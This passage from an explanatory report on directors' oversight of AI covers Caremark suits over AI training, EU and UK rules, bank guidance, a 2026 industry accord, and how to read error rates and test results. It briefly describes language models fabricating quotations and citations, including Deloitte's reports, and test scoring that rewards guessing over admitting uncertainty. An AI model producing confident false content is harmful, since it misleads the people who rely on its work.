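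The legal risks of AI are not always clear-cut, although one Delaware judge has written that legal risks are "black and white" and business risks "shades of gray". For example, under US employment law, a hiring model that rejects more women than men may be legal if the employer can show that its criteria are job-related and necessary. Directors who receive a report on that gap therefore don't know of a clear violation, and a court would probably give them the benefit of the doubt while lawyers determine whether the model is legal.

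### The first suits over AI

In May 2026, Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis wrote in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that no Delaware court had yet decided a Caremark claim about AI. None seems to have done so since, and no federal court seems to have ruled on the similar claims pending there, which mostly concern the books and other works that companies used to train their models.

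On April 24, 2026, a union pension fund sued 14 current and former directors and officers of Adobe. The complaint (Grant & Eisenhofer's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026)) concerns SlimLM, a set of small language models for phones. Adobe's researchers had written in a paper that they trained SlimLM on SlimPajama, a public dataset. According to the complaint, SlimPajama derives from an older dataset that included about 196,640 pirated books. The fund alleges that the directors and officers knowingly adopted an unlawful plan to "ask forgiveness not approval" and ignored many copyright suits against other AI developers. The fund wants damages paid to Adobe and changes to the company's governance.

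The suit against Microsoft's leaders, filed on June 30, is broader. Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy's *Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) alleges that 14 directors and officers let Microsoft and its partner OpenAI train AI on pirated works, and misled investors about this and about the success of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. It calls copyright mission critical for a software company, since Microsoft's products would be worth little without it. Microsoft is a Washington corporation, but the complaint relies on Delaware's futility test, which Washington's courts also follow.

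Both complaints allege that directors knowingly caused or allowed the company to break the law, which is the most extreme kind of Caremark claim. The leading example is Massey Energy, a coal company where an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010. The Court of Chancery found it plausible that Massey's leaders had chosen to flout mine-safety law to save money. Directors cannot defend such a choice as good business, even if breaking the law costs less than obeying it. A good reporting system helps directors accused of failing to monitor, but it can hurt those accused of knowing lawbreaking, because it shows what they knew.

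In the Microsoft complaint, Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy use the company's own disclosures as evidence that its directors must have known how the models were trained. Microsoft had told shareholders that its board "maintains direct oversight over AI strategy risk" and that a committee oversaw responsible AI. The inference is weak because a director can oversee AI strategy for years without hearing the name of a training dataset, and the Boeing ruling requires proof that a specific warning reached the board. Boeing's shareholders lost even though they had obtained internal board papers, whereas the Adobe and Microsoft complaints list mostly public sources, such as company filings and press reports.

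It is also hard to prove that directors knew the training was illegal, because the law was unsettled. The first federal ruling on whether fair use, an exception to copyright, can cover training generative AI came in June 2025, in a case against the AI developer Anthropic. Judge William Alsup found that fair use could cover training a model on lawfully acquired books, but not keeping a library of pirated ones. The plaintiffs in the Microsoft case argue that the directors should have acted after this ruling. The directors can answer that half of it favored AI developers. The federal court hearing the Adobe suits has accepted a similar defense before. In *In re Alphabet Derivative Stockholder Litigation*, it dismissed a claim because Alphabet's board had reasonably thought that YouTube complied with a children's privacy law.

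Neither case had got far by late summer. A second shareholder sued Adobe's executives in June (Daily Journal, *Adobe hit with derivative suit over AI training claims*, 2026), and the plaintiffs asked Judge Charles Breyer to combine the two suits. Adobe wanted them moved to Judge Scott Corley, who is handling the authors' copyright claims against the company (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Adobe seeks to relate recently filed securities derivative suits*, 2026). In the Microsoft case, the only later step on record seems to be a notice linking it to another shareholder suit over the company's AI products (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Copyright shareholder derivative suit plaintiff Anderson files notice to relate case*, 2026).

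Shareholders have brought similar suits over Alphabet (Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*) and Apple (Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*). All of these companies are in court as developers, over how they trained their models. A bank that buys a loan model faces different questions, so these suits may offer it little guidance even after judges decide them. But deployers also face the more general risk that a lawsuit over AI can lead to a second one against the board. The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability and insurance, predicts that privacy and discrimination cases will produce such follow-on suits too.

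### When AI decides what the board hears

Companies also use AI in compliance work, to flag suspicious payments, sort complaints from customers and staff, and decide which alerts a person should read. Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that such a tool becomes part of the reporting system that Caremark requires. Directors must then oversee the tool as well as the risks it reports.

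Matera's argument starts from a gap in the doctrine, which is that a board cannot consciously ignore a warning it never received. If a model sorts 10,000 complaints and wrongly discards the 40 that describe illegal lending, the directors have seen no red flag, and the miss alone does not make them liable. But they may see signs that the tool itself is failing, such as a sharp drop in alerts with no change in the business, or regulators and whistleblowers raising problems it never flagged. Matera would count these signs as red flags in their own right, so directors who saw them and kept relying on the tool could be acting in bad faith. Delaware law lets directors rely on experts and managers, but only in good faith, and he thinks they must revisit that reliance from time to time.

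This seems to be a correct reading of *Stone v. Ritter*, which refers to overseeing the reporting system, not only reading its output. But no court has tested it, and the second Boeing ruling would make such a claim hard to win. If managers told the board that the complaint sorter was missing cases and that they were retraining it, a judge would probably conclude that they were dealing with the problem. The argument may be more useful as advice to boards than as a legal claim. A board can ask staff to read a random sample of the complaints that the tool discarded and report how many it should have kept. This check takes little effort and gives directors some information that the tool has not filtered.

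### Care and skill in Britain

British law sets a lower threshold for liability than Delaware law. Section 174 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a director to use reasonable care, skill and diligence. A court compares her with a reasonably diligent person who has the knowledge and skill expected of someone in her role, and also takes account of any greater knowledge she actually has. She can breach the duty through carelessness, without bad faith. Unlike a Delaware company, a British company cannot remove the duty through its constitution. A director who used to run a data-science team would have to meet a higher standard on AI than her colleagues, but they could not defend themselves by saying they never understood the technology.

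Barings collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost more than £800 million while reporting large profits from supposedly low-risk trading. His superiors did not understand the business well enough to see that the profits were implausible. A judge later barred three of them from serving as company directors. He held that directors must keep up enough knowledge of the business to do their job, and that they may delegate work but must still supervise it. A board that accepts surprisingly good results from an AI system without asking how it gets them would be making much the same mistake.

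While a company is healthy, British law holds its directors to a stricter standard, but few people can enforce it. The SolarWinds directors would therefore have faced a greater risk of liability in London only in theory. A British shareholder needs a court's permission to sue on the company's behalf and risks paying the other side's legal costs if the suit fails. Such suits against the boards of large listed companies are rare. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* notes that a related duty, to act in the company's best interests, is also seldom enforced. Claims for carelessness more often come from liquidators, or from the government agency that seeks to disqualify directors, after a company has failed.

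### Would directors pay?

US directors rarely pay for oversight failures with their own money, although a court could hold them personally liable for AI failures, as law firms, insurers and conference speakers often warn. For a director to lose her own money, a claim must survive a motion to dismiss, the parties must fail to settle, she must lose at trial, and her insurance must not cover the loss. Few claims survive a motion to dismiss, and those that do usually settle with insurers' money, as the first Boeing case did. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, in *Outside Director Liability* (2006), found only 13 cases in about 25 years in which outside directors of public companies had paid damages or settlements themselves. Even Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that advises boards, calls liability rare where a company monitors its main legal risks, its committees respond to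 reports, and it documents what they did.

The warning is better founded for directors who know that a system is breaking the law and let it keep running, or who receive no reports on an AI system central to the business. Even directors who win a lawsuit must hand over emails and may spend years under accusation, and some shareholders will vote against them in the meantime.

Insurance is the part most likely to change. Directors' policies do not normally cover a company's copyright infringement, but they may cover a suit that blames the board for it, and The D&O Diary suspects that insurers never meant to take on that risk. Several insurers have drafted exclusions for claims involving AI. They have so far found it hard to impose them because companies can buy policies elsewhere, but that could change when prices rise. A Delaware company generally cannot reimburse its directors for derivative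 settlements, so under an AI exclusion they could have to pay those settlements themselves. Directors should read the policy's AI wording at each renewal.

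## What regulators and published guidance ask of boards

Courts judge directors after something has gone wrong, while regulators and professional bodies try to tell them beforehand what to do. There is now more of this advice on AI than a part-time director can read, and very little of it binds boards. The most important AI law, the European Union's AI Act, puts its duties on companies and barely mentions the people who run them, although slightly older European cybersecurity laws explicitly name directors.

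### The EU AI Act

The Act's main duties for deployers concern "high-risk" systems. These include software that screens job applicants, prices life and health insurance, or scores individuals' creditworthiness. The loan model would therefore count as high-risk if the bank used it on applicants in Germany, even if the bank were based in Ohio.

As a deployer, the bank would have to follow the developer's instructions and choose people with enough training and authority to oversee the model. It would have to keep the model's logs for at least six months and check that any data it feeds in are relevant and representative. If it had reason to think the model was endangering people's rights, it would have to stop using it and tell the developer and the authorities. Before first using the model, the bank would also have to assess in writing which groups it might harm and what the bank would do if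 that happened. The bank would have to tell applicants that a model is helping to decide on their loans, which would help with the problem described earlier that people may never find out a model was involved. Applicants badly affected by a decision could ask for an explanation of the model's part in it.

These duties take effect on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the technical standards that companies need were late, and legislators amended the Act in 2026 to postpone the duties. A system in use before the deadline is generally exempt unless someone later changes its design significantly, which gives companies some reason to launch early. A deployer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever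 is higher.

Other parts of the Act have applied since February 2025. They ban a few practices, such as using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. They also include a provision on AI literacy, which originally required developers and deployers to ensure "to their best extent" that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently, but set no syllabus, hours or test. The European Commission proposed moving this duty from companies to governments, and the 2026 amendments loosened it further. The provision covers people who operate or use AI systems for the company, so an outside director who never uses one probably falls outside it.

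The Act places none of its deployer duties on the board itself. The closest it comes is requiring developers of high-risk systems to set out the responsibilities of "the management and other staff" for quality control. Directors still cannot ignore the Act. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* treats the decision whether to deploy AI as part of the board's responsibility for strategy, however many AI committees the company has below it. The Act will also create the kind of specific legal obligation that was missing in the SolarWinds case. From December 2027, directors who know that the bank is scoring German applicants without the required human oversight will know that the bank is breaking the law.

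### European cyber law names the directors

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers medium-sized and large organizations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. It requires their "management bodies" to approve the organization's cybersecurity measures, oversee how staff carry them out, and take training. Governments must ensure that members of these bodies can be held liable for violations. If an organization in the most critical group ignores orders to fix its failings, the authorities can seek to temporarily bar its chief executive from managing it. NIS2 takes effect through national laws, which were due in October 2024, but many governments were late.

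Banks and other financial companies follow a more detailed law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied directly across the EU since January 17, 2025. DORA gives the management body ultimate responsibility for technology risk. The body must set the company's tolerance for that risk, approve the plans for keeping systems running and the policy on technology suppliers, review the budget, and set up channels for reporting major incidents to it. Each member must know enough to understand and assess technology risk, and must keep that knowledge current, including through regular training.

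DORA covers some of the risks of the loan model. The management body is accountable for the bank's preparations if the vendor's servers fail and the bank cannot process applications for two days, or if an intruder alters the model. But DORA probably has little bearing if the model runs as designed and wrongly refuses sound applicants in one district, because nothing has technically failed. The AI Act covers that kind of harm but does not explicitly assign duties to directors. Under these two laws, an EU bank's board therefore has explicit personal duties for the model's reliability and security, but not for its fairness.

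The difference comes partly from how the laws were designed. The AI Act follows the pattern of European product-safety law, which regulates those who make, sell and use a product. NIS2 and DORA regulate how organizations run themselves, so it was natural for them to assign duties to the people in charge. However, the "management body" in these laws can mean the executives rather than the directors who oversee them. German companies, for example, have a management board of executives and a separate supervisory board, and Germany's NIS2 law puts the duties on the executives.

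### Bank supervisors' expectations

Financial supervisors have given more guidance on what a board should do about models. A bank does not break the law by departing from this guidance, but its supervisor can ask why, inspect the bank more often and, in some cases, use other powers against it.

The Bank of England's statement on model risk is the clearest guidance on the board's role. It took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, and it covers all the models those banks rely on, including AI. The board should approve the policy on models, set a limit on the risk and receive regular reports against that limit. Directors should also understand the main limitations of the most important models and challenge their results. The bank must make a named senior executive accountable for the whole framework for managing model risk. A director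 at such a bank could reasonably ask for one page on what its loan model was built to predict and when it stops being reliable.

Canada's banking supervisor published a guideline in September 2025 that takes effect on May 1, 2027. It expressly covers AI and asks institutions to list their models, rate each one by risk and have independent staff review them. Most of these tasks belong to management, and a separate guideline on corporate governance describes what the supervisor wants from boards. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines specific to AI. The board and senior management would share responsibility for AI risk and include it in their general risk limits. Firms would have twelve months to adapt once the guidelines were final.

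| Rule | Who carries the duty | What it asks of directors | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The company | Nothing by name | Applies from December 2027 |
| NIS2 | The management body | Approve and oversee cyber measures, take training | In force through national laws |
| DORA | The management body | Set risk tolerance, approve plans and supplier policy, keep up knowledge | In force since January 2025 |
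| Bank of England on models | The board and a named executive | Set limits, challenge the most important models | In effect since May 2024 |
| Canada on models | The institution, mostly management | Little beyond the general governance guideline | In effect from May 2027 |
| Singapore on AI | The board and senior management | Oversee AI risk, include it in risk limits | Proposed in November 2025 |

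### The White House accord

The United States has no comparable AI rule for boards, but a 2026 accord includes a promise about them. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on September 29, 2026. It is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding".

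*Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) reports that the accord's signatories promise four layers of checks on frontier models, the most capable AI systems. The article quotes parts of the accord and paraphrases the rest. The first layer is a set of controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. For the fourth layer, each company designates an independent board committee to receive reports from all of these people and ensure that someone fixes the problems they find.

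The design resembles the three lines model, with an outside examiner added and a board committee at the end of the chain. On paper, the committee's job is demanding because the accord calls for it to ensure that problems are fixed, whereas directors in the second Boeing case avoided liability because they were trying to fix one. The accord also gives the committee a source of information outside management, which many boards lack.

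The pact is hard to enforce because its promises have no legal force, and a shareholder could not easily build a Caremark claim on a broken one. It fills a single page apart from the signatures and leaves a lot open, including how independent an evaluator must be. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter standards, but the question is fair, because a developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator can choose a lenient one. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the pact only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

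The accord imposes no obligations on the board of a company that only uses AI. The bank's directors could still apply the accord's fourth layer by having whoever tests the loan model report to a committee of independent directors.

### Codes, guides and standards

The UK Corporate Governance Code works by "comply or explain", so a company with a main London listing must follow each provision or say publicly why it has not. Under the Code, for financial years starting in 2026, the board should declare in the annual report whether the company's "material controls", its most important safeguards, were effective on the last day of the year. The accompanying guidance lists controls over new technologies, including AI, among those that may count as material. Most companies will make their first declarations in early 2027. Careless directors could already breach their statutory duties in Britain,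 but until now few have had to declare whether their company's safeguards work.

King V, the fifth version of South Africa's King Code, took effect for financial years starting in January 2026. It makes the board responsible for how the organization governs data and technology, including AI. Companies that adopt the code should explain how they apply each principle, even when they comply with all of them.

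Directors' institutes write more practical guides. The Australian Institute of Company Directors published *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* in 2024 with researchers at the University of Technology Sydney. The guide covers eight elements of AI governance, including accountability, skills, controls, effects on outsiders, and monitoring, and offers questions for directors to ask about each.

The US National Association of Corporate Directors' framework has four pillars: strategy, capital allocation, risk, and the board's own skills and processes. Sandlin and colleagues turn it into signs for directors to look for. Warning signs include running several pilots without deciding in advance what would count as success, and leaders being reluctant to stop the ones that fail. They advise boards to ask for a map of the company's AI tools that shows what data each can reach and who governs it. They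 also describe a company whose directors rehearsed a discrimination lawsuit over AI, which exposed gaps in its processes.

The American framework is as much about making money from AI as about preventing harm. One of its few numerical benchmarks is that perhaps 15 to 25% of pilots should go into regular use. This helps spot a company that experiments endlessly, but management can also raise the figure by launching systems that aren't ready. A board that adopts the measure should see it alongside each system's pre-launch test results.

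Technical standards are written mainly for management. The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Under "govern", a company should match its controls to the risk it is willing to take, keep an inventory of its AI systems, plan how to retire them safely, and prepare for failures in systems bought from others. Executive leadership should take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. An appendix lists the board among those responsible for governance but gives it no separate tasks.

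The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have two relevant standards. ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system for AI, with policies, impact assessments, internal audits and regular reviews by "top management". An outside body can certify that a company meets it. ISO/IEC 38507, which has no such certification, is for the board or its equivalent. It says that the board remains accountable for the company's use of AI, whatever it delegates.

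A director who hears that the company is "ISO certified" should ask what the certificate covers, because the company chooses the scope. A bank's certificate might cover the fraud team's software but not the loan model. Even a certificate that includes the loan model shows only that the bank has a system for managing the model. It doesn't directly measure how many applicants the model wrongly refuses.

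Voluntary standards can also carry some legal weight. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defense if it substantially follows NIST's framework for generative AI or another recognized framework.

### Agreement and conflict

Most of these documents agree on the basics. A company should know which AI systems it has, put someone in charge of each, and test the risky ones more heavily. The board should set limits and hear when the company exceeds them. It can delegate the work but remains answerable for it. This advice is sensible, but many boards have not followed it. In the survey that Sandlin and colleagues report, few boards had audited where their company used AI, only 23% had assessed how AI might disrupt the company, and only 11% had approved an annual AI budget.

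The guidance differs on who counts as "the top" of an organization. NIST assigns decisions about risk to executives, while ISO/IEC 42001 assigns them to "top management", which could mean the chief executive or the board depending on the organization. The White House accord calls for independent directors. DORA requires the management body to approve so many policies and plans that a US director might see the role as management rather than oversight. A multinational can satisfy all of them only by recording, for each decision, whether the board makes it, reviews it or is only informed of it.

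They also differ on what an individual director must know and on outside checks. DORA requires every member of the management body to keep up with technology risk, whereas the American framework addresses the expertise available to the board as a whole. The accord calls for an external evaluator, while the UK Code lets the board decide whether to seek outside assurance before declaring that controls work.

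The rules differ more fundamentally in whom they protect. The AI Act's impact assessment focuses on the applicant, while the American framework focuses mostly on the company's strategy, investments and reputation. A loan model that raised profits and drew no complaints could do well under the American framework but badly in the AI Act's assessment. The Australian guide includes affected people among its eight elements in an attempt to combine the two concerns, but it provides no way to determine how many wrong refusals a given profit is worth. Nobody else can really determine that either, so the board has to set the limit itself.

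### How would a director know?

A director can easily check some of these requirements, such as whether the bank kept six months of logs, whether the board approved a policy, and whether she attended the training. Judging whether AI literacy is "sufficient" or a control is "effective" is much harder.

Suppose the bank is listed in London and its loan model wrongly refuses applicants for six weeks in June and July. Staff find the error in August and fix it. The UK declaration concerns controls on the last day of the financial year, so in December the board might honestly declare them effective. It might also conclude that a control which missed the error for six weeks isn't effective, or that lending errors in one district were never material. The Code leaves all three judgments to the board, which is assessing its own work, so two careful boards with the same facts could publish opposite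 answers.

The standard expected of directors may also be rising. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, argues that directors who can use AI to analyze information may have to answer for risks that such tools would have revealed. She advises boards to build "sufficient AI literacy", the same loosely defined phrase that European legislators used. Her argument seems plausible over the long run, particularly under Britain's stricter duty of care, but it is too early to apply it to every director. In a July 2026 Deloitte survey she cites, nearly half of public companies had not yet formally enabled or standardized AI use in board work, and a court would struggle to call a tool standard practice when so many boards lack it.

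Vague rules are defensible because a rule precise enough for a bank's loan model would be absurd for a tool that summarizes meetings, and fixed error limits would soon be out of date. But vague rules give directors who want to comply little guidance, and they let those who don't care describe almost anything as compliance. A board can reduce the problem by writing its own definitions. For example, it might define a control as effective if it catches nine out of ten planted errors within a week, and test this by having internal audit plant errors.

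### The trouble with checklists

More detailed guidance would also have drawbacks. Critics of corporate governance codes have long complained that it produces box-ticking. A board that receives forty questions will tend to ask management for a reassuring answer to each, and management will learn how to write them. Companies also copy one another's wording, as the American banks complained about cyber disclosures. Working through the list leaves directors less time for the one system that worries the compliance staff, and completing it can make them overconfident.

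The strongest argument for the list is that many boards have not yet done the simple things on it. A crude checklist would have shown Blue Bell's directors that they had set aside no regular time to discuss food safety. The list also gives directors new to AI somewhere to start. A broad principle such as "oversee AI responsibly" is easier to satisfy with empty words than a request for a list of every model that affects customers.

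Studies of surgical checklists offer some evidence for both sides. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) found that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals introduced a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) found no significant fall in deaths at 101 hospitals after the province required checklists. One common explanation is that the eight hospitals trained their teams and took the checklist seriously, while many in Ontario simply filled in the form. Neither study randomly assigned hospitals to use a checklist, and results from surgery may not apply to boardrooms, but the contrast fits what critics of governance codes describe.

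Directors learn more by asking about a specific result than by asking whether a process exists. If they ask "Does the company test its AI systems for bias?", management can simply say yes. Management can answer "Which system did worst in its last bias test, and what happened next?" only if someone ran the tests, and the answer gives directors a particular result to discuss.

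## How to read error rates and test results

If a director asks which AI system did worst in its last test, management will usually answer with a percentage. Figures such as "99% accurate" or "no failures in testing" are easy to misread, even though reading them takes only school arithmetic.

### Why answers are only probable

The bank's loan model is a classifier, a system that sorts cases into categories. It uses patterns in past loans to calculate a score for each applicant, such as a 7% chance of default. If the scores are well calibrated, about 7 in every 100 applicants with that score will default, but nobody can tell from the score which 7. The head of lending sets a cut-off, and the bank refuses everyone who scores above it. A stricter cut-off prevents some bad loans but turns away more people who would have repaid, and no cut-off eliminates both errors unless the model is perfect.

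Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also work with probabilities. They produce text one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, the model calculates how likely each possible next piece is, given the text so far, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. Two customers who ask the same question may therefore get different answers. Reducing the randomness makes the answers more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

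Programmers can usually trace a mistake in ordinary software, such as a wrong interest calculation, to a line of code and fix it for good. A trained model has no such line. Its developer can retrain it to make an error rarer, but can seldom promise that the error will never come back.

A director should ask how often the system is wrong in this use, and who decided what counts as wrong. To answer adequately, management needs to give a rate from the company's own cases and name the people who judged them. For a classifier, management also needs to explain why it chose the cut-off score.

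### Made-up facts and sources

Language models sometimes produce a fact, quotation or source that does not exist, which is called a fabrication or "hallucination". Citations are especially prone to this because they follow a pattern of author, title, journal and year, which a model can fill with likely words whether or not the article exists. Models learn fluent wording from their training text and word false statements as smoothly as true ones, so directors don't get the warning that a manager's hesitant or muddled answer would give them.

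Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute hallucination partly to how developers score models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that sometimes answers "I don't know". Letting a model search documents helps, but the model may still cite a real document that does not support its claim.

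Deloitte Australia ran into trouble using AI for work that most companies would rate as low-risk. The government had hired the firm to review the computer system behind its welfare penalties. Newsday reported that the firm's 237-page report, published in July 2025, contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to academic papers that do not exist. According to the Department of Finance's *Deloitte Letter* (2025), in which the firm explained the errors, staff had used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations, and had given the tool the full list of sources.

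The Greens, an Australian political party, said in a press release about a Senate hearing (2025) that Deloitte had refunded A$97,587 of a A$440,000 contract. The Finance Department had learned of the errors from the media. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that by December the department was reviewing whether Deloitte should remain an approved supplier.

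In a second case, in October 2026, Western Australia sought a refund of the A$166,000 it had paid Deloitte for a study of university mergers, according to *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026). Deloitte had used AI for research, summaries and proofreading, and the study cited sources that do not exist. The study also gave the total of two costs as A$399 million instead of A$659 million, though it is unclear whether AI caused that mistake. The government said it had heard that the errors did not change the findings. It has since suspended Deloitte from state work, according to *Debacle Reported by Deloitte suspended by WA government after AI* (Cedar News, 2026).

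A director could ask which of the documents the company sends out contain text from a language model, and who checks that text against its sources. An adequate answer includes clerical uses such as formatting, the name of someone who opens each source, and a recent count of errors, such as how many of the last 200 citations did not exist or did not support the claim.

### 99% accuracy over a million decisions

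Suppose a bank's software decides whether to block each of a million card payments, and management reports that it is 99% accurate. It gets 1% of those decisions wrong, which is 10,000 errors.

This estimate assumes that the error rate from the test also holds for live payments, and that every decision is clearly right or wrong. It is an average, so the actual number of errors will vary. If errors were independent, like coin tosses, the total would usually fall within about 200 of 10,000. But software errors often share a cause. One out-of-date file could produce 4,000 errors in a week, all in the same district.

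Ten thousand errors may still be an improvement. If the bank's staff used to get 3% of these decisions wrong, the software has prevented 20,000 errors. The total also doesn't show how serious the errors are. Blocking an honest payment embarrasses a customer at the till, while approving a fraudulent one can empty her account, but both count as one error in an accuracy figure.

Directors can ask how many errors the company expects in a year and who will be affected by them. An adequate answer gives the number of people or payments affected as well as a percentage, and it reports the two kinds of error separately. It also compares each kind with its rate under the previous process and explains how a customer can get a mistake corrected.

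### Why most fraud alerts can be wrong

An insurer buys a fraud detector that catches 95% of fraudulent claims and clears 95% of honest ones. Suppose 1% of claims are fraudulent. Most people would expect nearly all of the alerts to be right, but only about 16% are. Here is what happens to 10,000 claims:

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Cleared | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
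| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 95 of the 100 fraudulent claims. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 honest ones, which is 495. Of the 590 alerts, 95 (16.1%) are correct.

The reason is the base rate, the share of all claims that are fraudulent. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of the honest claims produces more alerts than all the fraud does. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, about 68% of the same detector's alerts would be right. If one claim in 1,000 were fraudulent, fewer than 2% would be.

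The calculation assumes that both 95% rates hold for live claims and that the insurer knows how common fraud is. The second assumption is weaker because an insurer knows only about the fraud it has found.

Overall accuracy is almost useless for judging this detector. It classifies 95% of claims correctly, but software that cleared every claim would be correct on 99% of them and catch no fraud.

Whether 16% is good enough depends on what the insurer does with an alert. An investigator who picked claims at random would find fraud in one of every 100, so by checking flagged claims she finds fraud about sixteen times as often. If the insurer instead denies every flagged claim automatically, it rejects the claims of 495 honest customers in order to stop 95 fraudsters.

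A director should ask how many of every 100 alerts are correct. An adequate answer is based on alerts that staff have investigated, not on the supplier's marketing. It also includes an estimate of how much fraud the detector misses, which requires staff to check a random sample of cleared claims, and the time an honest customer waits for payment after a false alert.

### What a test with no failures can prove

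A customer-service chatbot that correctly answers all 300 questions in a staff test could still fail on about 1% of questions. A chatbot with a 1% failure rate has a 0.99 chance of getting any one question right, so its chance of getting all 300 right is 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 4.9%.

Statisticians start from the 5% and look for the highest failure rate, p, that would still produce a clean test that often:

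(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

If no test fails, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If the chatbot had failed once in the 300 tests, the limit would rise from about 1% to about 1.6%.

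The "95% confidence" for this limit means that if the true failure rate were above 1%, a test like this would reveal at least one failure more than 95% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this particular chatbot fails on less than 1% of questions.

The calculation also assumes that staff drew the 300 test questions at random from the questions customers ask, that one failure does not make another more likely, and that graders notice every failure. Teams often break these assumptions unintentionally. Three hundred versions of the same ten questions provide little more evidence than ten questions would. If a team fixes each failure and reruns the same 300 questions until none fail, the final score shows mainly that the team fixed the system's answers to those questions.

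When management reports a test with no failures, a director should ask what failure rates the test rules out. Management should be able to say how many cases staff tested, how they chose them, and what the upper limit on the failure rate is, then convert that limit into failures per year. If a chatbot answers a million questions a year, a test of 300 questions with no wrong answers is still consistent with nearly 10,000 wrong answers a year.

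### Groups that do worse than the average

Suppose the loan model decides on 10,000 applications, 9,500 from a city and 500 from a rural district. It makes the wrong decision on 2% of the city applications (190) and 20% of the rural ones (100). That is 290 errors in all, so management can truthfully report 97.1% accuracy even though the error rate is ten times higher for rural applicants than for city applicants.

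Breaking the result down by group helps only if each group is large enough. If the test included just 30 rural applicants and the model got them all right, its error rate for that group could still be nearly 10%.

Directors also have to decide which gaps between groups matter. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* that if two groups default at different rates, an imperfect model whose warnings are equally reliable for both must wrongly flag a larger share of one group's borrowers who repay, or miss a larger share of one group's borrowers who default. A supplier can therefore often find a measure on which its model looks fair.

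*Mobley v. Workday* shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether a gap exists. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring software and got none of them. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes one of the disputed tools, which compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and grades the match from "strong" to "low". The order let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. The court found the claim plausible enough to continue, but has not found that the software is biased.

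More than 15,000 people have joined the lawsuit. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse class status for the wider discrimination claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of these people. It also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data Workday had to hand over contained no ages. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

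Workday has its own bias-testing data, but a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects it, Law360 reports. A company that shows privileged results to its customers may lose that protection, so an employer can't count on seeing its supplier's bias tests, even though the employer rejects the applicants.

So the employer has to run its own tests, and to do that it must know which group each applicant belongs to. This information can be hard to get. US lenders, for example, generally may not ask applicants for most non-mortgage loans about their race, so testers estimate it from names and addresses, which adds errors.

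A director should ask which group gets the worst results from the system, and how large the gap is. An adequate answer gives the number of people tested in each group, along with the false positive and false negative rates, and names any groups the company could not measure. "We found no evidence of bias" is not an adequate answer if the company lacked the data to check.

### When the world or the model changes

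A test measures one system at one time. Drift is the gradual change in results as the data or the users change. A loan model that the bank's vendor trained when interest rates were low may underestimate defaults after rates rise. Users can also cause drift, for example when fraudsters learn which claims get through, or when staff start asking legal questions of a chatbot that the company tested only on holiday rules.

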